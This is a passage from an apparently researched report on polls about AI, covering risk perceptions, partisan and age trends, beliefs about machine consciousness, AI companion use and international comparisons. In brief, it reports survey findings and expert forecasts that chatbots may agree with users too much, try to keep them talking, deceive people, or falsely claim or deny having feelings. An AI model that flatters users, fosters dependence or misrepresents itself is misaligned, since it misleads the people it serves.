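| Elimination of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| Greater economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

The risks may rank in this order partly because people have already heard of computer break-ins and layoffs. Still, a third of the public is a large share for a catastrophe that has never happened. Nearly the same share (34%) saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier, which it already does for many users.

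The job figure is consistent with other polls. In Pew's June survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and Gallup found 79% expecting a reduction within ten years. People are much less worried about their own jobs. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% expected fewer job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, though that was up from 21% a year earlier.

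The 62% in the Ipsos poll refers to people who come to depend on AI, not to AI systems that escape human control. Quinnipiac University came closer to that subject in September, when it asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Humans using AI worried 52% more, and autonomous agents 33%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from the same month, similarly reports that most people worried that AI models would harm people on their own, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others.

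People can worry more about one AI risk and still consider another important. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, about as many as wanted it to protect workers. Only about half said the same of promoting technological innovation. When Quinnipiac asked what American AI companies should do, 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose slowing down.

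### Party

For several years Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats, but this reversed in 2026, according to Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (September 2026). The table gives the percentage of each group who were more concerned than excited about AI. Pew counts independents who lean towards a party as members of it.

| Year | All | Republicans | Democrats | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
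|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 31 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 45 | 31 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 59 | 46 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 55 | 46 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 50 | 51 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 49 | 56 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

The national figure has been flat since 2023 only because Democrats became 10 points more concerned while Republicans became 10 points less concerned. Democrats overtook Republicans around 2025, when Pew Research Center (2025) found the two parties level. Concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties hardly changed. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58% to 75%, while the share of Republicans barely changed, from 70% to 68%.

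Cues from party leaders would produce roughly this pattern, since committed partisans tend to follow their leaders most closely. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and strongly supports building data centres. But distrust of those in control would also produce it, and Pew's question cannot separate the two explanations. Without taking a cue from anyone, a liberal Democrat may think AI is more dangerous with a Trump administration overseeing it, and a conservative Republican may find that oversight reassuring.

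The gap between the parties varies by question. In the Ipsos poll, 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was almost twice as wide on economic inequality, with 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans seeing a high risk. In the AP-NORC poll, about three quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast.

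Much of the difference between Democrats and Republicans is in how strongly they worry. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI, but 89% and 78% were at least somewhat concerned. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) likewise reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious" in September.

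The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans had a negative view of AI's effect on the country, a gap that chance could produce in a sample of that size. CBS News reported that views on AI "don't closely follow age or partisanship". That fairly describes general attitudes toward AI, but not the most serious worries.

### Age, sex, education and use

Young adults' views of AI have changed the most. In Pew's surveys, the share of people under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021, the lowest of any age group, to 55% in 2026. In the 2026 survey, 73% of them expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% two years earlier. Gallup found a similar change, with 47% of people under 30 saying that AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. Pew found that concern fell among people aged 50 to 64, from 59% in 2023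 to 47%.

Whether the young or the old are most worried about AI depends on the question. People over 65 are still the most likely to be more concerned than excited, at 59%. But young people are the most pessimistic about AI's effect on the country or society. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 47% of people under 30 expected a negative impact on the United States, compared with 30% of those over 65. Ipsos found that 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. One possible explanation is that older people are uneasy about AI in their daily lives, while younger people are thinking about careers that AI could change. Quinnipiac found little difference between generations in concern about AI, with 35% of Generation Z and 39% of baby boomers very concerned.

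Women are more worried than men. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned, while 5% of women and 12% of men were not concerned at all.

People with and without a college degree were about equally likely to be very concerned about AI (39% and 38%). But graduates were more likely to be at least somewhat excited about it (43% against 31%) and at least somewhat concerned (86% against 77%), so they seem to have more opinions about AI in both directions. People who said they knew a great deal about AI were the most likely to be very concerned, at 50%, and people who said they knew hardly anything were the least likely, at 31%. This counts against the idea that fear of AI is mostly a fear of the unfamiliar, although respondents rated their own knowledge, and someone who reads a lot of alarming news may feel well informed.

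People who use AI more are less pessimistic about it. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion. When they considered both use and how much people had heard about AI, only use predicted a less negative outlook.

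People who dislike AI are likely to avoid it, which would produce the same gap even if trying AI reassured no one. Young people have also become more pessimistic while using chatbots more than older people do, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that use reassures people. Heavy users were about as likely as non-users to oppose new data centres in their area (60% and 64%) and to expect AI to harm personal privacy and data security (69% and 68%).

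### How firm the views are, and why people hold them

Poll percentages don't show how much thought people gave their answers, but interviewing the same people twice provides some evidence. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 people in February–March and June–July 2026. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country barely changed, from 42% to 39%, which is within the margin of error. Individual answers changed more. The correlation between a person's first and second answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that people kept exactly the same positions relative to one another and 0 would mean that the first answer did not help predict the second.

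That is a moderately stable opinion. For comparison, the correlation for how often people had used AI in the past month was 0.66, and people can report their use from memory, though it really does change. Views on local data centres were less stable, with a correlation of 0.55, and opposition rose from 49% to 61% in the same four months. The researchers did not ask about human survival, and opinions on that could well be less stable because few people have occasion to think about it between surveys.

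Many people who expect disaster from AI give it little weight when they think about politics. In the poll that Jain reported, only 6% of voters named AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not name AI. They may not fully believe their own answer, or they may think the danger is decades away or that voting won't affect it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who took part in the AP-NORC poll, brought up *The Terminator* and told a reporter, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". His main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

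Pollsters sometimes ask people for their reasons, but usually have them choose from a short list. Quinnipiac offered opponents of local data centres three possible reasons, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. The list had no option for people who objected to AI itself. CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways. This might mean that worry about jobs makes people more pessimistic about AI's other effects, or that people who are pessimistic in general are also pessimistic about AI.

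Even when two totals come from the same poll, they don't show whether one attitude causes the other. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. At least 47% of respondents must have been in both groups. The overlap would be about 54% if the two attitudes were unrelated, and could be as high as 73% if everyone who feared for human survival also distrusted the companies. The totals would be the same in all three cases.

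## Surveys on whether machines can feel

Pollsters ask about machine feelings far less often than about AI's dangers or its effect on jobs, and most of the detailed evidence dates from 2024 or earlier. Published estimates of how many Americans think AI is already conscious or sentient range from about one in ten to two thirds. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers asked and how they counted the answers.

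### The two-thirds figure

The best-known survey result comes from *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, a 2024 paper by the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming. The University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works, said in a press release that two thirds of people surveyed think tools like ChatGPT "have some degree of consciousness". Colombatto went further in the release, saying that for most of the public, "AI consciousness is already a reality".

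The 300 American participants rated ChatGPT's capacity for subjective experience on a scale from 1 (clearly had no experiences) to 100 (clearly had them). About a third chose 1. The headline figure of two thirds counts everyone else equally, whether they answered 2 or 100, so it is the share of people who would not rule out consciousness completely. It includes anyone who was merely unsure, unless they chose 1.

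Intermediate ratings are also ambiguous. A rating of 20 could mean that ChatGPT has a one in five chance of being conscious, or that it is certainly conscious but only faintly. The press release uses the second interpretation. *AI and Consciousness* (Comșa, 2026), a review by a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses the first and describes participants as willing to attribute "some possibility" of consciousness to chatbots.

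Comșa cites another study, from 2023, in which most participants attributed at least some consciousness to GPT-3 (an early language model), a voice chatbot and a robot vacuum cleaner. If most people attribute some consciousness even to a vacuum cleaner, attributing some to ChatGPT probably doesn't reflect a belief that would change how they treat it.

Colombatto and Fleming also found that people who used ChatGPT more often attributed more consciousness to it. In the press release, Colombatto says that "a conversation alone" can lead people to think a machine has a mind. The survey can't show whether this is true, because people who already think ChatGPT has a mind may enjoy chatting with it more and so use it more often. The release also suggests that belief in AI consciousness could increase trust in AI. According to Comșa, a later study by Colombatto and others suggests instead that people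 who attribute more consciousness to an AI may be less willing to follow its advice.

### The AIMS survey

A yes-or-no question gives a much lower figure. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies the moral standing of animals and machines, has run the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS) since 2021. Respondents read a definition of sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering, then answer yes, no or not sure to whether any existing robots or AIs are sentient. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports on 3,500 people who took part in 2021 and 2023. In late 2024, the AIMS team surveyed one sample from its usual suppliers, Ipsos and several other survey panels, and a second from Prolific. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and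 Anthis, 2026) compares the two.

| Wave | Source of sample | Say sentient AI already exists | Support banning the development of sentient AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Ipsos and other panels | 18% | 58% |
| 2023 | Ipsos and other panels | 19% | 62% |
| 2024 | Ipsos and other panels (1,099 people) | 17% | 66% |
| 2024 | Prolific (1,510 people) | 11% | 57% |

The share of respondents who think sentient AI already exists hardly changed between 2021 and 2024, although ChatGPT was released in that period. Opinion on whether sentient AI is possible was just as steady. In 2021, the Sentience Institute found that 35% thought it possible, 24% thought it impossible and 42% were unsure. In the comparable 2024 sample, the figures were 35%, 25% and 40%.

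Comșa writes that the public is increasingly ready to attribute consciousness to AI. AIMS provides some support for this. Pauketat (2026) reports in *2025 End of Year Summary* that average ratings of AI's mental capacities and of moral concern for its welfare both rose between 2021 and 2023. But these averages can rise without anyone going from thinking AI isn't conscious to thinking it is.

One likely reason for the steadiness is that many people who say yes are not thinking about chatbots. The survey asks about "robots/AIs", which could include androids from films, and Anthis and colleagues found that people saw less of a mind in language models than in "robots/AIs" in general. Another likely reason is that the sample included some of the respondents, described earlier, who say yes to everything. Prolific and the panels behind the main AIMS sample are both opt-in, and their quality checks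 may differ. If the true figure were 11%, a sample in which about 7% of people always said yes would produce 17%.

Respondents who always say yes can't be the whole explanation, because the two 2024 samples differed even more in their other answers. On Prolific, 64% said that no sentient AI exists and 25% weren't sure, compared with 45% and 38% in the main sample. Prolific's users were better educated, more liberal and less religious, and they knew AI better, with 64% having had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% in the main sample. Pauketat and colleagues consider their main sample more representative because it matches the census on education and income as well as on age and sex. Demographics and experience with AI mostly failed to explain the gaps between the samples, accounting for only 4% of the gap in moral concern about AI. Researchers therefore can't turn Prolific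 results into national ones by reweighting.

Within the samples, people with more exposure to AI tended to see more of a mind in it, as in the Waterloo study. But the Prolific sample, which had much more exposure overall, saw less of a mind in AI than the main sample did, averaging 40.6 against 45.6 on the team's index of mind perception. Something else about Prolific users makes them more sceptical, and it outweighs any effect familiarity may have.

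In 2021, AIMS respondents put the chance of sentient AI within 100 years at 60% on average, and in 2023 their median guess was that it would arrive in five years. The 2023 question, which began "If you had to guess", was how many years it will be until robots/AIs are sentient. This wording assumes that they will be, so people who doubt it will ever happen had no natural way to answer. The five-year median therefore probably overstates how strongly the public expects sentient AI.

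### AI researchers and the public

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked for probabilities instead. In May 2024 they put the same questions to 825 American adults on Prolific and 582 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. Only 6.2% of the researchers who received the invitation took part. The invitation mentioned AI but not consciousness, so the low response rate probably didn't skew the sample toward people with strong views on machine minds.

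Dreksler and colleagues told respondents that subjective experience covers perceptions as well as feelings such as pleasure and pain. About half the respondents estimated the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by each of three dates. All respondents estimated the probability that no such system would ever exist. The table shows the median answers.

| An AI system with subjective experience will exist | AI researchers | US public |
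|---|---|---|
| Already, in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

Researchers and the public did not differ significantly in the dates at which they thought the chance would reach 50%, based on a curve fitted to each person's forecasts. They disagreed most clearly over "never", to which the public gave more weight.

Forecasts vary much more within each group than between the two groups, so knowing whether someone does AI research does little to predict what they expect. A quarter of the public put the chance of "never" at 3% or less, and another quarter put it at 70% or more. Among researchers, the corresponding figures were 1% or less and 50% or more. Both groups rated their confidence in their own forecasts at only about 50 out of 100.

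The other half of the respondents were given a probability and asked for the year. Among both researchers and the public, the median year for a 50% chance of subjective experience in AI was 2050. For a 90% chance, the median was 2100 among researchers and 2075 among the public. The public's answer of 2075 is hard to reconcile with its median of 60% by 2100 and a 25% chance of never. Respondents in this half could not answer "never", and Dreksler and colleagues warn that this may have made their forecasts too early. The five-year AIMS median has the same weakness.

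Dreksler and colleagues also asked people to guess the median answer that others would give. The public's median guess was that AI researchers would put the chance by 2034 at 50%, twice the researchers' actual 25%. The public's own median was 30%, which suggests that people did not simply adopt what they thought the experts believed, since their answers should then have been nearer 50%. They may have discounted the researchers' supposed confidence, or formed their own view without thinking about researchers at all.

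All of these answers are now dated, since respondents had in mind the chatbots of spring 2024, and many had used those very little. The Prolific sample may also have been more sceptical than the country as a whole, judging by the AIMS comparison later that year.

### Whose judgement people would accept

Dreksler and colleagues asked how important the opinions and expertise of eight groups should be in deciding whether an AI system has subjective experience. The answers are better evidence of whose authority people accept on this issue than answers to a general question about trust in "experts" would be. The table adds together the shares who answered "very important" and "extremely important".

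| Whose opinion and expertise | US public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical AI experts and researchers | 78% | 77% |
| AI ethics experts and researchers | 77% | 66% |
| Neuroscientists and psychological scientists | 73% | 75% |
| Moral philosophers | 56% | 48% |
| Philosophers of mind | 54% | 58% |
| The AI system itself | 48% | 34% |
| The public | 45% | 32% |
| Policymakers | 33% | 23% |

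About three quarters of the public in this sample would give a lot of weight to scientists and AI specialists on machine sentience, while only a third would give as much to policymakers. The public ranks people who build or study AI slightly ahead of people who study minds, and well ahead of philosophers of consciousness. AI researchers also rank their own field first, but only narrowly. Subjective experience is at least as much a question about minds as about software, so the public may be giving the most authority to people with only part of the relevant expertise.

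The ratings are limited because people rated each group separately and could call all eight extremely important. They also measure importance rather than trust, and someone may want neuroscientists to have a say without being ready to believe them. The list left out company executives and journalists, and "technical AI experts" covers both professors and engineers at the companies that sell chatbots, so a respondent who trusts only one of these had to give a single answer. Prolific users are also more educated and more liberal than the average American, which may make them more respectful of scientists.

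Nearly half the public would give a lot of weight to what an AI system says about whether it can feel, compared with a third of researchers. Comșa argues that asking, the best way to find out whether a person is in pain, fails for chatbots. They learn from human writing, which is full of reports of feelings, so they can produce such reports whether or not they feel anything, and their makers then train them in how to answer. Asked for Comșa's paper in March 2026 whether it was conscious, Google's Gemini 3 Flash replied that it was not, and many other current systems gave similar replies. Comșa thinks these answers very likely reflect the training and not self-examination. If half the public treats a chatbot's answer as important evidence, a company that trains it to deny or profess feelings can influence public belief, even among people who would never believe the company's own statements.

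Both groups gave a median estimate of 60% for the chance that humans would be able to tell whether an AI had subjective experience. The median person would want to be about two thirds sure that a system had subjective experience before giving it any moral consideration.

### Why the estimates differ

The three main surveys look contradictory, with two thirds of people seeing some consciousness in ChatGPT, fewer than a fifth saying that sentient AI exists, and a median probability of 5%. They could all describe the same population. In the answers that Dreksler and colleagues collected about 2024, at least a quarter of the public put the probability at zero, half put it at 5% or more, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. Different ways of counting these same answers give very different headlines:

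- Counting everyone above zero, as the two-thirds headline does, gives somewhere between half and three quarters of the public.
- Counting only people who think it more likely than not gives less than a quarter, which is consistent with the 11% to 19% who said yes in AIMS.
- The median is 5%, and the average is 16%, because a minority of confident believers pulls it up.

The AI researchers' median was 1%, so at least half of them gave a probability above zero. Under the counting rule behind the two-thirds headline, most of them would also count as attributing some consciousness to AI. The University of Waterloo's release contrasts the public's belief with the view of "most experts", who deny that current AI could be conscious, but much of that contrast would disappear if both groups had answered on the same scale.

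Results also vary partly because surveys use different definitions. AIMS asks about sentience, while other surveys ask about subjective experience, which is broader. Dreksler and colleagues suspect that stressing pleasure and pain makes people more sceptical. Some surveys also ask about a particular product and others about any robot or AI anywhere, and Pew Research Center found that people picture different things when they hear "AI".

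Dreksler and colleagues listed 13 tasks and asked which ones an AI could do as well as a skilled human only if it had subjective experience. The public was more likely than researchers to say this about working as a therapist (68% against 43%), acting as a fair judge (61% against 33%) and writing a complex book (56% against 34%). Only 31% of the public said it about chatting convincingly online. This may be another reason the AIMS figures did not change after ChatGPT arrived, since most people already believed that a machine could talk like a person without feeling anything.

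Millions of people now discuss their mental health with chatbots, and some find it very helpful. People who believed in 2024 that good therapy requires feelings could conclude that chatbots feel something, that chatbots aren't good therapists, or that they were wrong about therapy. No published survey has followed the same people to see which conclusion they reached.

### Bans, rights and danger

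Estimates of support for banning sentient AI vary as widely as estimates of belief in AI sentience. In the 2024 AIMS wave, 66% of the main sample and 57% of the Prolific sample supported banning its development. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues a few months earlier, 31% of the public thought governments should ban AI systems with subjective experience, while 41% disagreed.

Part of the gap comes from how support is calculated. Pauketat and colleagues exclude people with no opinion, while Dreksler and colleagues include them, along with the 21% who neither agreed nor disagreed. Removing both groups from Dreksler and colleagues' figures raises support to 43%, which is still well below AIMS's 57% on the same platform. The rest may come from the wording. AIMS respondents had just read a definition that mentions suffering, which is a reason to object. Dreksler and colleagues also offered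 milder measures, and 66% agreed that governments should regulate now. The AIMS team's publications give two figures for support in 2023, 62% and 69%, so the rise from 58% to 66% over three years is at best weak evidence that support grew.

AI researchers were much more opposed to restrictions. Two thirds disagreed with a ban, and 59% disagreed that developers should never build such systems, compared with 31% of the public.

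People may want a ban to spare machines from suffering, or to protect humans from machines with wants of their own. In the 2024 survey, 59% of the public agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without, and 14% disagreed. Among researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. So for many people, believing that AI can feel would be another reason to fear it. Dreksler and colleagues say their data can't separate concern for humans from concern for AI.

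Concern for the machines themselves is limited. Dreksler and colleagues asked whether society should protect the welfare of various groups for their own sake. Among the public, 91% agreed for animals and for the environment, 49% for businesses, 43% for AI with subjective experience, and 22% for AI without it. If they were confident that an AI had subjective experience, 77% would hold it accountable for its actions, but only 48% would give it legal protection from mistreatment and 36% would give it some civil and political rights.

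Anthis and colleagues found similar support for legal rights in 2023, when 38% favoured them for sentient AI. In a June 2026 poll of 2,585 registered voters, reported by the news site The Lion, 11% said that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood, while 77% said that AI should always be a tool under human control. These two surveys can't show whether support for rights has fallen, because the 2026 question didn't stipulate that the AI could feel, put rights and personhood in the same option, and set both against human control, which most people favour.

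In the 2026 poll, 11% of Republicans, 11% of Democrats and 12% of independents chose rights or personhood, a similarity that the poll's wording can't easily explain. The parties are now far apart on AI's effect on inequality and the pace of its development, but machine rights have apparently not become a partisan issue, so voters may have few cues from political leaders to follow. Age made more difference, with 21% of people under 30 choosing rights or personhood.

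### Newer surveys and the users of AI companions

Nobody has published a large national survey from 2026 that repeats the 2024 questions about machine sentience. Pauketat mentions a 2025 wave of AIMS and a supplement to it but gives no results. The other recent evidence comes from single questions that aren't directly comparable with the older ones.

YouGov's *How likely do you think it is that some artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) asked 3,516 adults in April 2025 about the chance that AI will one day be conscious. The words "some" and "eventually" make the question easy to agree with. Someone who is certain that no present system is conscious can still call future consciousness very likely, so the question belongs with forecasts such as the 60% chance by 2100 and doesn't measure beliefs about today's chatbots.

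The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against dangerous AI, asked about feelings in a quiz on what AI can do. It reports that many Americans readily recognise that AI can recommend films and translate correctly, and that it cannot experience genuine emotions. Fewer than half correctly judged AI's ability to deceive people. Respondents who think AI has emotions score as less knowledgeable. The median AI researcher would have agreed with this marking in 2024, but the question is disputed, and people may answer differently when they think they are being tested.

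People who use AI for companionship are the most likely to attribute feelings to it. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports on a May 2026 survey in which YouGov screened internet-using American adults for Elon University and classed 27% of them as companion users, meaning that they used AI chatbots for emotional or social purposes. The share was 36% among people under 30, 14% among those over 65, and two thirds among daily chatbot users.

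Rainie and Husser then questioned 1,000 companion users in detail:

- If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% would miss it a lot and 40% a bit.
- 39% tell AI things that they would not tell other people.
- 20% said that AI seems more reliable or supportive than their friends or family.
- 54% think that AI is smarter than they are.

Attachment was much stronger among heavy users, 44% of whom would miss these conversations a lot, compared with 6% of light users. This resembles the Waterloo finding that frequent users see more consciousness in ChatGPT, but attachment doesn't measure belief in sentience, because a person can miss a chatbot without believing that it has feelings. More than a third of users also said that AI seems to agree with them too much, 27% said that it seems to want to keep them talking, and 15% said that it makes them feel less in touch with reality.

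If companionship does lead to belief in machine feelings, it could affect a quarter of internet users, which is a large group and probably larger than when researchers last asked the main questions. The older figures could then be too low for the end of 2026. But they could still be right, since they barely changed after ChatGPT arrived. Comșa notes that people still attribute much less sentience to AI than to living creatures, which is another reason for caution.

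### What experts expect the public to believe

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise, including philosophers, AI researchers, professional forecasters and specialists in digital minds, meaning computer systems with subjective experience. Respondents were asked to assume that someone creates the first digital mind by 2040 using machine learning, the method behind today's AI, and to estimate what proportion of citizens would believe ten years later that digital minds exist.

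The median answer among the 51 participants who responded to the question was 60%. Group medians were fairly close, ranging from 55% among digital-minds researchers to 66% among philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Individual forecasts varied widely, and about a third probably lay more than 20 points from the average. The forecasts are also conditional on conscious machines really existing, which the experts thought only 50% likely by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who find digital minds plausible or important.

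A figure of 60% would be more than three times the 17% who said in 2024 that sentient AI already exists. The participants gave reasons for and against expecting such a rise. AI systems can argue their own case in human language, which animals can't do, and people form friendships and romances with them. But people may refuse to recognise a mind when doing so would be expensive, as they have with farm animals, and may raise the standard for what counts as a mind whenever a machine meets it. Some will reject the idea that machines can feel on religious grounds, and fear of AI could make people defensive towards machines that claim to feel. *What will society think about AI consciousness?* (Caviola, Sebo and Birch, 2025) also uses attitudes to animals as a guide, and discusses economic, social and psychological pressures.

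Participants in the forecasting survey also gave a median 88% chance that at least 10,000 digital minds would consistently claim to have feelings. Their median estimates were that 14% of sociable AI systems would falsely claim to have experiences and that 11.5% of real digital minds would falsely deny having them. Such errors would matter a great deal if nearly half the public still gave a lot of weight to the system's own opinion.

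Participants also suggested that belief in digital minds may be more common in societies that trust scientists and academics. This holds only if experts come to agree that such minds exist. Most experts now think current systems are probably not conscious, so people who trust them have more reason to doubt a chatbot that says it has feelings than people who distrust them. Experiments can test whether expert endorsement changes people's beliefs, but they can't predict which view experts will endorse.

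## Differences between countries

Americans worry about AI more than people in most other countries do, so American polls are a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) compares 25 countries using the question about concern and excitement that Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021. Pew surveyed 28,333 people in the other 24 countries between January and April 2025, and 5,023 Americans that June.

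In the United States and Italy, 50% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16% in South Korea. The share was nearly as high in Australia (49%), Brazil (48%) and Greece (47%) as in the US, while India (19%) and Israel (21%) were close to South Korea. The median across countries was 34%. Adults who were more excited than concerned outnumbered those who were more concerned than excited only in Israel and South Korea.

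Some of this 34-point spread comes from how people answered. In South Korea 61% chose the middle option, more than anywhere else. In India 26% chose none of the three options, and excluding them raises the concerned share to 26%, still well below the median. Pew also surveyed people by phone in 13 countries and in person in ten, while Americans and Australians mostly answered online. People may admit worry more readily online than to an interviewer, and the United States and Australia are among the three most worried countries. But Italians, surveyed by phone, were just as worried as Americans.

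Opinion can vary more between age groups within a country than between countries. In Greece, 59% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 18% of those under 35. That 41-point gap is wider than the one between the US and South Korea. In the US, the age gap was only 7 points.

### Online surveys in poorer countries

Most other international surveys are online. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* covers 30 countries. On average across these countries, 52% of respondents were excited about products and services that use AI, and 53% were nervous about them. Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia were among the most excited. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses Ipsos data from 2022 to 2025 and finds a similar pattern. Southeast Asians were the most optimistic about AI and the most likely to trust their governments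 to regulate it, while North Americans and Europeans were more sceptical.

For *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), the public relations firm Edelman surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of five countries on whether they embraced or rejected the growing use of AI. The table shows the results beside Pew's for the same countries, except China, which Pew did not survey.

| Country | Trust AI (Edelman) | Embrace it (Edelman) | Reject it (Edelman) | More excited (Pew) | More concerned (Pew) |
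|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 87% | 54% | 10% | – | – |
| Brazil | 67% | 35% | 24% | 10% | 48% |
| Germany | 39% | 16% | 42% | 17% | 29% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 18% | 46% | 13% | 39% |
| United States | 32% | 17% | 49% | 10% | 50% |

Both surveys found more negative than positive opinion in Germany, the UK and the US, but their results for Brazil differ. Edelman's Brazilian respondents look enthusiastic, while Pew's are among the most worried people in the world. The questions differ and Edelman polled Brazilians at least five months after Pew did, but the most likely reason is that the surveys reached different people. Pew interviewed Brazilians in person, and 30% of them had heard nothing about AI, a group that rarely joins online panels.

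Online surveys are probably less representative in poorer countries. Pew found that 35% of Indians and 49% of Kenyans had heard nothing about AI. Edelman (2026), which measured trust in institutions in 28 countries, surveyed India and Kenya online and matched its samples to the population on age, gender and region, but not on education or income. In many of Pew's countries, people with less education and people who use the internet less were more likely to be mainly concerned about AI, so online surveys that miss them will make poorer countries look keener on AI than they are.

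Home interviews have a drawback too, because they reach many people who have no opinion to report. In Kenya, 91% of adults answered Pew's question about concern and excitement over AI, so at least 40% gave an opinion despite having heard nothing about it.

### Sensing consciousness in AI

There is less international evidence on machine sentience. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that gathers public views for use in AI policy, runs online discussions every two months with about a thousand people from some 70 countries. According to its *Global Dialogues*, the project recruits participants through Prolific, and they spend 15 to 60 minutes answering questions and discussing issues on a platform called Remesh.

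In one round, 36.3% of 1,023 participants had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious, according to Agnew, the project's research director. The Collective Intelligence Project presents this as more than a third of "the global public". The question combined two experiences, so the figure includes anyone who felt understood by a chatbot without thinking it conscious. Participants also reported how an AI had seemed to them, not what they believed about it. The sample averaged about 15 people from each of 70 countries, far too few to represent any of them, although the Collective Intelligence Project described the sample in another round as stratified and representative. Prolific's American users are also unrepresentative of their country, and its users elsewhere may be too.

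The widest reported gap was in agreement with a statement that began "I will always perceive AI as a well-oiled machine" and went on to deny that AI is conscious. Between 93% and 100% of participants in Arabic-speaking regions agreed, compared with 19% to 22% in Southern Europe. The project reports a gap of up to 78 points.

The groups were probably small. Earth Species Project's *What the World Thinks About AI and Animal Communication* (2025) describes a similar round with 1,057 participants and eight languages, so some language groups may have had only a few dozen members. If each group had 20 people, the true figure behind a result of 100% could be as low as 83%, and the true figure behind a result of 20% could be as high as 44%. The gap would then probably be real, but it could be half as wide as it looks. It is also the largest of many possible gaps, and selecting the largest tends to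 exaggerate the difference.

The statement is also hard to translate and interpret. "Well-oiled machine" is an English idiom of praise, and a literal translation could sound odd or insulting. Because the statement includes the word "always", someone who thinks that today's chatbots feel nothing, but that later ones might, has good reason to disagree with it.

The Collective Intelligence Project concludes that scepticism about AI consciousness is often a shared cultural norm, while belief tends to come from personal experience. Its main evidence is that sceptics differed more between cultures than believers did (0.327 against 0.239 on its measure of divergence), and that believers described things a chatbot had done, such as changing its tone, while sceptics gave flat denials like "It is just a bot".

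The divergence scores fit this reading, and small sample sizes do not easily explain them. Chance usually makes smaller groups look more different from each other, so noise alone should have raised the score for the roughly 370 believers more than the score for the roughly 650 sceptics. But translation or religion could also make sceptics differ between cultures. The near-unanimity in the Arabic-speaking regions is consistent with a shared norm, while Southern Europe shows no such norm.

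The difference in people's explanations is weaker evidence, because the question encouraged it. Participants had to describe the "specific thing(s)" an AI had said or done that gave them the impression that it understood them or seemed conscious. People who had felt this could describe an experience, while the others could offer only general reasons. Some of the experiences were also rather ordinary. For example, 45 participants agreed that the AI had given the feedback they expected.

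Another result from the same round suggests that a machine's behaviour could persuade some sceptics that it is conscious. When the project asked what would persuade people that an AI was conscious, 58.3% found spontaneous questions that suggested curiosity at least somewhat convincing. Only 36.3% had ever sensed understanding or consciousness in an AI, so at least 22% of participants had never sensed either but found such questions at least somewhat convincing. They make up more than a third of the people who had never sensed either.

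### Trust in scientists and trust in regulators

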